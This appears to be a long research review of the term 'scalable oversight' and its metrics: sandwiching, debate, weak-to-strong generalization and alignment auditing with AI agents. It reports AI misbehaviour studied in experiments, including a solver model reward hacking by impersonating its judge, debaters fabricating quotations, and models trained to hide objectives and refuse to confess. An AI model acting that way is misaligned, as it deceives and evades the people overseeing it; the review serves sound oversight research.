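This reason is weaker now than it was in 2024. Shah and Farquhar use "alignment evaluations" for a set of tests that includes checking whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, and "alignment auditing" for a more automated approach. A researcher who wants to say that she is judging a model rather than its abilities can use either phrase instead of "scalable oversight".

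Schwettmann argues for a wider meaning than any Marks proposed. She says scalable oversight has classically been about whether developers are training an AI to match human judgements, or whether it does its tasks accurately. She wants to ask what it would mean to oversee a full AI system deployed in the world. Even if a model matched human preferences perfectly, she argues, people would have to keep measuring how well it was doing its job. She cites a principle from Richard Cook's work on complex systems, that operating without failures requires close contact with failure, and concludes that people should continuously measure how close a system is to failing.

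Suppose the company connects its bug-fixing AI to a new release tool that skips the tests. The model hasn't changed, and all its earlier grades were correct, but faulty fixes that the tests used to catch now reach customers. Someone clearly has to watch for this, but Schwettmann presents her question as a step beyond the classic meaning, so her talk is better evidence that the work is important than that people already call it scalable oversight. If the term covered the fix, the model and the release tool, a company that claimed to have improved its scalable oversight would tell its customers very little.

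### Why nobody defines the term as comparing two models

Marks defended pairwise discrimination only as a simplified research problem. The assumption that exactly one of the two models is good helps make the problem precise, but it would be a strange part of a definition of scalable oversight. Under that definition, a company with only one model, or with two bad ones, would have no oversight problem.

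In RLHF, raters often compare two answers and pick the better one. This is a form of trajectory-level oversight, even though it's pairwise, because the raters are comparing what a model did on two occasions, and both answers may come from the same model.

Whether the exercise captures most of the technical difficulty, as Marks thought, depends on which difficulties are counted. It captures much of what is hard about judging a model by its internals, which was Marks's main interest. But it doesn't require setting a standard that a single model must meet, or finding the inputs on which a model misbehaves. If those turn out to be the harder parts, solving the exercise would help less than he hoped. Researchers take that risk with any simplified problem, and it can be worth taking if they don't mistake the exercise for the whole problem.

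### How people used the term from 2023 to 2026

The commenter called scalable oversight the current standard approach to assessing actions on particular trajectories. He cited, among others, the researcher Ansh, who in 2023 described it as making the supervision signal stronger. The aim is to amplify an AI system's overseers until they are more capable than the system, and to keep them ahead as it improves. This often involves using the system itself, for example by having it argue against another copy.

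Ansh contrasted this with weak-to-strong generalization, which leaves the overseer weak and tries to get a strong model to learn the right thing from her imperfect labels. One of the post's examples combines the two. A rater compares two responses, asks the model to criticise both, picks one and says how confident she is. The developer then trains only on the comparisons she was confident about. The criticism helps her judge, so it is scalable oversight in both Ansh's sense and the commenter's. Dropping the doubtful comparisons may help the model learn more than she could teach it directly, though it doesn't make her a better judge.

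This supports the commenter's view of what the overseer judges, because Ansh was writing about labels for a model's answers. But Ansh linked the term to training and didn't define it by excluding what the model might do elsewhere.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) write in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that scalable oversight can be a training method that makes honesty the best policy for a model, or a run-time check that catches a model when it says something false or does something bad.

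The run-time reading is close to the commenter's definition. The training reading adds that an overseer's influence on training depends on how she would grade runs that haven't happened. In one of their own examples, a judge believes everything an honest model tells her, so her verdicts are nearly always correct. But she would also have approved a lie, so the model has no incentive to be honest. The commenter can accept this addition, because he wanted a better *procedure* for judging actions, and believing everything is a poor procedure even when the current model is honest.

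Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also describe scalable oversight as one approach to weak-to-strong generalization, in which the weak party supplies the reward. Ansh had called the two approaches orthogonal, so there is no standard boundary between scalable oversight and even weak-to-strong generalization, the idea closest to it.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the widest statement of scalable oversight's goal, which is to keep AI systems aligned with human intent even when they surpass human expertise. Taken literally, that would include most alignment research. But the survey describes the problem fairly narrowly, tracing it to two practical difficulties, the cost of having people evaluate a system often and the complexity of what they have to evaluate.

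Anthropic's use is similar. In a forum comment on terminology, DanielFilan quoted the company's account of what can go wrong with human feedback. People may not be able to give accurate enough feedback to train a model to avoid harm "across a wide range of circumstances". The AI may fool them, or giving correct feedback may take more effort than they can manage at scale. These problems all concern feedback, but the passage also covers how the model behaves in many situations.

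Google DeepMind changed its name for scalable oversight to *amplified oversight*. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) still mentioned a scalable oversight subteam. In April 2025, Dragan and colleagues wrote about amplified oversight, meaning the ability to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad at achieving its objective. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the challenge of combining humans and AI to supervise AI systems, even as those systems surpass human experts, and studies how to check the facts in individual outputs. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the aim as letting weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training.

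The company's researchers have also set an exact standard for feedback on a single input and output. It should be as good as if the person giving it understood all of the AI's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on her decision. They present this as a less ambitious version of judging all the AI's outputs correctly. This is probably the best evidence for the commenter's view, because the researchers considered both goals and used the name "scalable oversight" for work on judging a single output.

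More recent papers often define the problem by whether the AI is more capable than its overseer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of this work produces training signals, but that after deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents (AI systems that take a series of actions) to use during deployment. It credits the 2016 paper with the problem of supervising AI that may be more capable than its evaluator, but the owner of the cleaning robot in that paper could recognize a clean office and only lacked the time to inspect it.

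*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the 2016 and 2022 definitions side by side. It says there is no documented case of a leading lab using such protocols in production, and that its authors know of no literature on scaling *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output. The first claim could still be consistent with what Bengio and colleagues write about developers using AI to oversee AI, if developers mostly use simpler AI reviewers rather than debate or the other protocols that researchers have designed. Whether the leading labs already practise scalable oversight would then depend on whether the term covers these simpler reviewers.

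The uses compare as follows:

| Source | What the overseer judges | Who judges | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansh | A model's answers | Overseers strengthened with AI help | Better training labels |
| *AI Alignment* | An AI system's behaviour | People | Keeping the system aligned |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | What a model says or does | A person or a weaker model | Rewarding honesty in training, or catching bad outputs at run time |
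| Dragan and colleagues | An AI's answers | People, helped by AI | Feedback for building an aligned system |
| *Confirmation bias* | A stronger system | A weaker system | Reliable supervision |
| Jain and colleagues | Facts in a model's output | People and AI raters together | More accurate oversight |
| Schwettmann | A whole deployed system | People and specialised AI agents | Knowing how close it is to failure |
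| *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* | An agent's actions | A possibly weaker evaluator | Safety during deployment |
| Shah and Farquhar | A strong AI's behaviour in training | Weak overseers | Good incentives |
| Bengio and colleagues | AI systems that supervise other AI | People in charge of them | Keeping oversight verifiable |
| *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* | One model's answer | A weaker overseer, often a user | Deciding whether to accept it |

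The commenter was right that people usually use "scalable oversight" to mean judging answers and actions, or giving feedback on them. The main exceptions are Schwettmann, who says she is going beyond the classic meaning, and Bengio and colleagues, who write about oversight in general. But he overstated how settled the term is. Hardly anyone else explicitly excludes a model's behaviour on other runs, and people disagree about whether the purpose is to train a model or to check it at run time. A researcher who used the term for a method of scoring whole models would surprise many readers, but no agreed definition rules out that use.

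### The proposed replacements

*Amplified oversight* describes the usual approach well, since the overseer gets help until she can do the job. It also avoids implying that the methods will scale. One alignment researcher thought "scalable oversight" wasn't an ideal name because they were sceptical that debate and similar methods would scale to arbitrarily powerful models, and thought people working on these methods should aim at AIs of roughly human ability or somewhat above. But if amplified oversight means combining humans and AI, as it does for Jain and colleagues, it excludes three specialists who spend a month on the cryptographic change without any AI help, even though they would have solved the commenter's problem.

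In the same discussion, someone else preferred *recursive oversight* for methods that use weaker AIs to help oversee stronger ones. The central example was iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier ones. The first researcher asked whether the name also covered help from AIs of similar strength, as in debate, and pointed out that the original category was even broader because it included training human overseers better or giving them ordinary software. The second person then suggested defining recursive oversight as techniques that try to bootstrap from weak oversight to stronger oversight, and accepted that this excluded debate. Under that definition, *recursive oversight* is a reasonable name for one family of methods, but it doesn't replace *scalable oversight* as the name of the problem.

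DanielFilan appears to use the word *camouflage* for cases where the human doesn't have enough information to give good feedback, which Anthropic includes under scalable oversight. He thought his own usage was slightly better and found the word useful when explaining things, but he wasn't sure it was worth trying to make people change. The word fits a security hole hidden in cryptographic code, and it would separate that case from the thousands of ordinary changes that nobody has time to read. Both have counted as scalable oversight for years, so the distinction is useful even if other people don't adopt the word.

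Marks lacked a name for working out whether a model is good or bad. None of the three proposals would have given him one, because they are all about judging what an AI has done or getting help with that judgment.

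## What counts as progress when answers are judged

To tell whether a method helps someone judge AI answers, researchers need to test it on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They also have to choose a score, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. They might measure how often the judge is right, how much she improves with help, how much better the AI does by telling the truth, or how well an AI performs after training on her verdicts.

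### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called *sandwiching*, in which a model is better at a task than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The first group tries to get the model to do the task reliably without the experts' help. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or reading medical research. When they think they have succeeded, doctors check the results. If the doctors find mistakes, the researchers try another method. The researchers hope to find one that works the first time, so that people can use it on tasks for which there are no experts.

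Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The test therefore measured whether people gave correct answers with the model's help, whereas Cotra's experts would grade the model's behaviour at the end.

The questions came from two sets and had four choices each. MMLU consists mostly of practice exam questions, some at professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which is too little time to read a story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

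| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 written chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, voting as a group | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On QuALITY, people who copied the model's answers would have gone from 48.6% to 59.2% without overseeing anything. It is therefore more useful to compare people using the model with the model at its best, which they beat by about ten points on both sets. They did this by questioning it closely. Some asked a separate true-or-false question about each choice, in a new conversation each time, so that the model couldn't just defend its last answer. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and looked for them in the story.

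The results look worse if a company plans to act on confident answers. With the model's help, people's average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. The group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

The experiment was also very small. Five people worked on each set, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did better alone than the model did, so the model wasn't sandwiched. The participants saw the right answer after every question, which no real overseer would. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the test.

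### Judge accuracy in debate

Sandwiching became the main way to test debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used QuALITY again but hid the stories from the judges. Two copies of an AI that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

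The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The AI had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The table again gives percentages of correct answers, but with only two choices this time, guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
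| AI | 48 | 54 | 76 | 93 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 (earlier estimate) |

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by having them write several arguments and picking the one that a simulated judge rated highest. This made the AI judge less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate, because persuasion in debate helped the side with the right answer more. If this pattern holds, a developer could get better verdicts by training AIs to win debates.

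Consultancy may be an unfairly weak rival, however. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers who introduced it as a baseline pointed out that the AI judge in this experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Let t be the share of right answers that the judge accepts from the consultant, and f the share of wrong ones. Since each kind comes up half the time,

accuracy = ½t + ½(1 − f)

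A judge who believes everything accepts every truth and every lie, and so has an accuracy of 50%. This judge had an accuracy of 54% and an average belief of 90%, which means it accepted 94% of truths and 86% of lies. Much of debate's 22-point lead therefore came from the judge's gullibility. The speaker added that in later work with a better calibrated judge, more skilled debaters still improved the judge's accuracy.

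Another concern is that the debaters had a story the judge couldn't see, so it isn't surprising that she did better after reading quotations from it than when she had no information about it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran similar tests on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were AIs, most of them weaker than the debaters.

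Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did little or no better than having the judge answer alone. On the text-only tasks of this kind, debate helped one of the two mid-strength judges, GPT-3.5, but had no clear effect on the other. It made both the weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, less accurate. On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it was shown the text.

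The ranking of debate and consultancy also changed when the researchers let the AI choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did worse with debate. But when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing the error in a debate.

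Suppose an AI answers 84 out of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always agrees with it is right 84 times but never catches a mistake. A more sceptical judge, who accepts nine in ten of the right answers and rejects four in ten of the wrong ones, catches about 6 mistakes but is less accurate overall, because she is right only about 76 + 6 = 82 times.

### Paying for the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built their benchmark around this problem. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so the trusting judge in their example would score over 90%.

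They proposed measuring how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They called this the *agent score difference*. To calculate it, researchers run the same question twice, telling the AI to defend the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. Let p(T) be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(F) the probability that she gives to the wrong answer after the AI has argued for that. Then

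agent score difference = log p(T) − log p(F)

If a judge believes the truth with probability p(T) = 0.8 and the falsehood with probability p(F) = 0.6, her score, ln p(T) − ln p(F), is about 0.29, so the AI does slightly better by being honest. A judge who believes everything has p(T) = p(F) = 1. Both logarithms are then zero, so her score is zero even if the AI has never lied to her.

The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. They do add up to 1 in a debate where identical debaters speak at the same time, since the judge reads the same two arguments whichever side the researchers are scoring. In that case, the new score measures much the same thing as the judge's accuracy. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable way to score this kind of debate, but not the consultancy it was compared with.

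The new score also allows for a judge who hears no arguments. Her probabilities add up to 1 as well. If she is usually right, her score measures how much an AI would gain by agreeing with what she already believes.

In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The formula they give simplifies to 2(p(T) − p(F)), so the score runs from −2 to 2. They tested several ways of judging answers to 100 school mathematics problems:

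| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but only by a small margin. A score of 1.24 means that the unaided judge gave the right answer an average probability of 81%. After a debate with simultaneous arguments, the average was 85% or 86%. Hearing only one side's argument, which the researchers used as a simple model of RLHF, made no real difference compared with hearing nothing.

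The result for consultancy is more striking, because consultancy is supposed to be the one-sided argument plus a chance for the judge to ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that talking to the AI made the judge easier to manipulate. That may be so, but the instructions also differed. The consultant was told that its arguments didn't have to be correct and that its only goal was to convince the judge. The AI in the one-sided condition had to argue as well as it could for its answer, but its instructions didn't explicitly allow false arguments. Running both conditions with the same instructions would show how much the conversation contributed.

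The experiment used only one judge, GPT-4o mini, and three arguing models, two of which were tested both with and without a calculator. It also relied on models that lie when asked. A model with its own reasons to deceive might lie more skilfully or choose different questions to lie about. The averages also don't show rare failures, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also examining the questions on which honesty was rewarded least.

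The agent score difference compares honesty with deception, but it measures the method of judging rather than the model, since the same model plays both parts. A high score for a question about the bug-fixing AI's code would mean that lying about this code earns less than telling the truth. It wouldn't show which of two models would lie, or whether the winner of this exchange would be honest about the next piece of code.

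### Improvement on the judge's first answer

Researchers can also separate a method's effect from what the judge already knows by asking her the question before and after using the method. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did this with 507 people and several AI judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their subject, for example that no such aircraft had ever existed. Participants chose between two specific claims, read what copies of Claude Opus 4.5 said about them, and chose again.

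Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. Consultancy lowered it from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. These results are probably the best recent evidence that debate helps people when the arguments can't rely on quotations from a hidden text.

But the before-and-after score makes debate look slightly better than it is. The debate group started below 50%, so people who forgot their first answers and tossed a coin would also have improved. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. Coin tosses would have produced about 46 right answers, a gain of 8, which is roughly half of the actual gain of 15. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so coin tosses wouldn't have improved its score.

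On final accuracy alone, debate led consultancy by nine points. With 92 people in one group and apparently 80 in the other, that gap is only slightly more than one standard error, so it is weak evidence that debate is better.

Carro and colleagues also checked whether people learned about the wider subject. After a debate on one claim, a separate group answered a question about a related claim and got 58.4% right. That was close to the 57.6% for people asked about the debated claim, but not significantly above chance.

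AI judges had mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall wasn't quite statistically significant. A much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

So people did better than Claude Sonnet 4 at improving their judgments, as the paper's title implies, but they were still much worse judges. Even after a debate that seems to have misled it, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time, against 58% for the people. A company that wants the most accurate verdicts on these questions should therefore use the AI, but the improvement should matter more to a researcher who wants to know whether debate will help on questions the judge can't already answer.

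The high starting scores may also explain why debate helped most of the AI judges so little. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters can teach little to a judge that is already right nine times in ten, and they may confuse it.

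Groups of people did better than individuals. Combining several people's answers, with more weight on the confident ones, gave an accuracy of 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other first did not improve accuracy further. For AI judges, no voting method produced a significant gain from debate.

Other researchers have tried to make the judge's task easier by changing the debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AIs work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler questions that a weak judge can check. It reports that judge accuracy improved by 12.9% on average. This looks promising, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much a dishonest AI would gain by steering the collaboration.

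### When the verdicts train the AI

In all these experiments, the judge's verdicts had no consequences for the AI. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* noted that researchers had shown supervisors could become more accurate, but that their goal was to train models to be more truthful. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) took this further step with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

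One copy of a model, Alice, solves a problem, and another copy, Bob, has to convince a judge that the solution is wrong. The judge, a smaller model that doesn't learn during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes are for Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The developer trains the model on both roles. The researchers compared this with training in which the judge sees only Alice's solution. In both cases, they used the correct answers only to measure the results, not for training.

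Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising, but after a while her accuracy fell, so anyone who saw only the rewards would have thought the training was going very well. She had learned to write comments pretending to be the judge or Bob. Nearly a third of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

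Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. A judge who accepts every solution gets 0 by the usual convention, even if most of the solutions are right, so the coefficient, like the agent score difference, doesn't reward a judge for accepting everything. With Bob taking part, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

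Alice's highest accuracy was 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with him. When the researchers replaced the judge with a program that checked her answers against the correct ones, it was 77.3%. They summarised this as the share of the gap that debate closed:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

The improvement was only two percentage points, but they thought it mattered more that accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. If further training makes the AI worse, its peak accuracy is a poor measure of the model the developer ends up with.

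Debate worked only with restrictions on Bob. In early trials, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because their length impressed the judge. A 150-word limit solved this, though it may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors. The researchers think training with debate will usually teach AIs to fool the judge without such restrictions.

Even with the limit, better answers didn't always come with better arguments. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Alice still became more accurate than she did without Bob, especially when she had a chance to reply. This was progress in the quality of the solutions, but plainly not in the honesty of the debate.

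Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026. There, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could reason. If the aim is to train a better solver, the experiment was a success, but it is a warning to anyone who wants reliable verdicts from the judge.

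### Training a strong model on weak labels

The idea of measuring how much of a gap a method closes comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which Burns and colleagues used in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023):

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the small model label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
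3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A large model that copied the small model's answers would score 0.

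The large model can beat its supervisor because it may already know most of what it needs from earlier training, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 code changes as safe or unsafe and gets 100 wrong. If her mistakes are careless, "is this change safe?" explains her labels better than any other simple rule, and a strong model may learn it. But if all 100 mistakes are changes with guessable keys, which she approved because she has never understood that problem, the rule "would she approve this?" fits her labels perfectly.

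Burns and colleagues therefore looked at how far strong models imitated their supervisors' mistakes. They also added a training term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the supervisor's labels. This improved results on most of their language datasets. It presumably helps only if the strong model's predictions are better than the supervisor's labels, which the developer would have to assume.

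Later work has found limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested image classifiers and found that the PGR fell steadily as the supervisor lagged further behind the student, which is discouraging because the method is meant for large gaps. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traced the limits mainly to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It recommended against training for too long on weak labels, because the student then learns the supervisor's errors too. It also proved that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the supervisor by at least the amount that they disagree.

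The PGR needs care because it depends on what researchers put at each end of the gap. The 45% in the debate experiment uses ordinary training with an AI judge as its lower end. The original formula would use the supervisor's own performance. The judge in that experiment solved 66.7% of the test problems, which gives

PGR with debate = (74.74 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 0.76

PGR without debate = (72.63 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 0.56

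The comparison is rough, because the usual procedure first trains the judge on correct answers, and that judge had no such training. Debate still does better, but the same results now appear as 76% against 56% instead of 45% against nothing. A PGR also doesn't show the size of the gap. Going from 90% to 91% with a ceiling of 92% gives the same score as going from 50% to 70% with a ceiling of 90%.

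It isn't clear that a high PGR is progress on scalable oversight. In the example with 1,000 code changes, training the strong model doesn't correct the reviewer's 100 mistakes. If the model writes better code than her flawed labels would suggest, the company has a better coding model, but she is no better at judging its next change. By the commenter's narrow definition, oversight hasn't improved. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) supports the same conclusion, since it describes scalable oversight as *evaluation* methods that remain effective as models reach broadly human-level performance.

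Others classify weak-to-strong generalization differently. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues listed it among the scalable oversight proposals that sandwiching could test. This makes sense for Cotra's original version of sandwiching, in which non-experts may train the model however they like and experts grade what it does. *Confirmation bias* groups weak-to-strong generalization with protocols that help a weaker system judge, among several lines of work on using that system's judgments to improve a stronger one.

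The answer may depend on what the strong model learns to do. If it learns to review code rather than write it, its verdicts could replace the reviewer's, and the company would have a better way to judge each change. But when the model and the reviewer disagree, the company would have to decide which to believe. Researchers can look up who was right in an experiment, whereas the company would need some other reason to trust the model, such as a debate about the change or a test that shows whether the keys are guessable.

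## What counts as progress when models are judged

A debate about one code change can help a company decide whether to trust a model's claims about that change. Before letting the model review all the company's code, the company would also want to know whether the model has a hidden goal or habit. An *alignment audit* is an investigation of one model to look for such goals or habits.

It is hard to tell how well an audit works on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what the auditors should find. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and see whether the auditors find it.

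### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues set up a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever would score well with reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters in RLHF. The model could describe this objective but was trained not to reveal it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

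With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The result doesn't show how often auditors would wrongly flag a sound model.

The teams had to say what was wrong with one model, rather than choose between two, as in pairwise discrimination, or give the model a score. But they had to be able to discover what a model does on inputs nobody has thought of yet, and any good metric for whole models would depend on that skill.

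### AI agents as auditors

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start each run without that knowledge, so researchers can repeat a game many times and get a meaningful success rate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three agents, each with a different job.

The first agent investigates a model freely, using conversation, training data and interpretability tools. It won the hidden-objective game 13% of the time, and often lost because it fixed on an early guess. When many copies worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance, ten attempts would include at least one success 75% of the time, but someone would still have to identify the successful one. Anthropic used the same game to develop and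 test the agent, so these figures may be too high.

The second agent receives a description of a behaviour, such as flattery, and writes a test of how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, its test separated models with the behaviour from models without it. This is close to pairwise discrimination, except that the agent is told in advance what kind of bad behaviour to look for. The test can also score a single model, though only for that behaviour.

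The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and picks out the worrying ones. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts it had flagged. The agent judges single conversations, and the person uses those verdicts to judge the model.

### Marks's case for a score

Marks thought the method for comparing tools was the most important part of this work. In August 2025, he argued in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that auditing researchers should try to build tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on standard tests. People who design neural networks already agree on measures of success, such as how well a network predicts text after efficient training. Alignment researchers mostly don't, so they argue about whether debate or interpretability is working and defer to a few prominent people.

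Under his proposal, someone with a new tool for finding differences between two models would give it to an auditing agent and see whether the agent won more often. Although the resulting score is meant to help people judge models, it would measure the quality of the tool rather than the models, so it could rise every year while the models that companies released got worse.

Marks admitted that the tests weren't ready. The only good target for open-ended audits was the model with the hidden objective, which one researcher estimated had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. Its training data also included documents that more or less explained its objective, a weakness that a real model might not have. An auditor who found one of these documents would immediately understand most of the problem.

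He also worried about relying entirely on planted faults, since a tool might find those and miss the ones that arise naturally. He suggested testing agents on released models with known problems, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for being sycophantic. Researchers would have a list of real faults to look for, though they couldn't be sure the list was complete.

A commenter strongly disagreed with the whole idea, arguing that great science produces new ways of describing the world that can't be compared with the old ones on a single scale, and that machine learning is dangerous partly because its researchers chase numbers instead of explanations. Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.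 The commenter answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve.

People could still develop deeper theories under a standard test, but the test could undervalue them. If a theory helped people find a kind of fault that no one had thought to plant, the success rate wouldn't change until someone built a target with that fault.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

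Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, then built 56 more targets. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and making up citations about AI safety, and trained four models for each. Two of the four learned the behaviour from sample conversations and two from fictional documents describing it. The team then trained the models not to confess. It showed all of them good examples of keeping the secret, and also penalised one model in each pair for confessing.

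An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools.

| What the agent could use | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5 |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0 |
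| Many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2 |
| Many replies whose first words are fixed | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9 |
| Changes to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper AI wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

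One of the behaviours shows why varied prompts help. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. But when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work at different AI companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

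The bad behaviour was easy to see once the agent had asked the right question. Many of the agent's failures came from not thinking of that question, which is the problem the commenter on Marks's 2024 post wanted to leave out of scalable oversight. The agent also sometimes misjudged what it saw. One model became more and more cheerful as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though the Petri summaries described it directly.

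Tools for looking inside the models gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the harsher training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Interpretability had been important to winning the hidden-objective game, so a tool's value seems to depend heavily on the model being audited. The tools' outputs are also long and noisy, and a more capable agent might get more out of them.

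Because the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, one that always listed the same common faults could be right about some models without talking to them. If its list covered five of the 14 behaviours, it would score 36%, about the same as the agent with ordinary conversation. But it would do equally well on all four groups of models, because each group has the same 14 behaviours. The real agent's success, averaged across all the tools, ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest, so it can't have relied on guessing alone.

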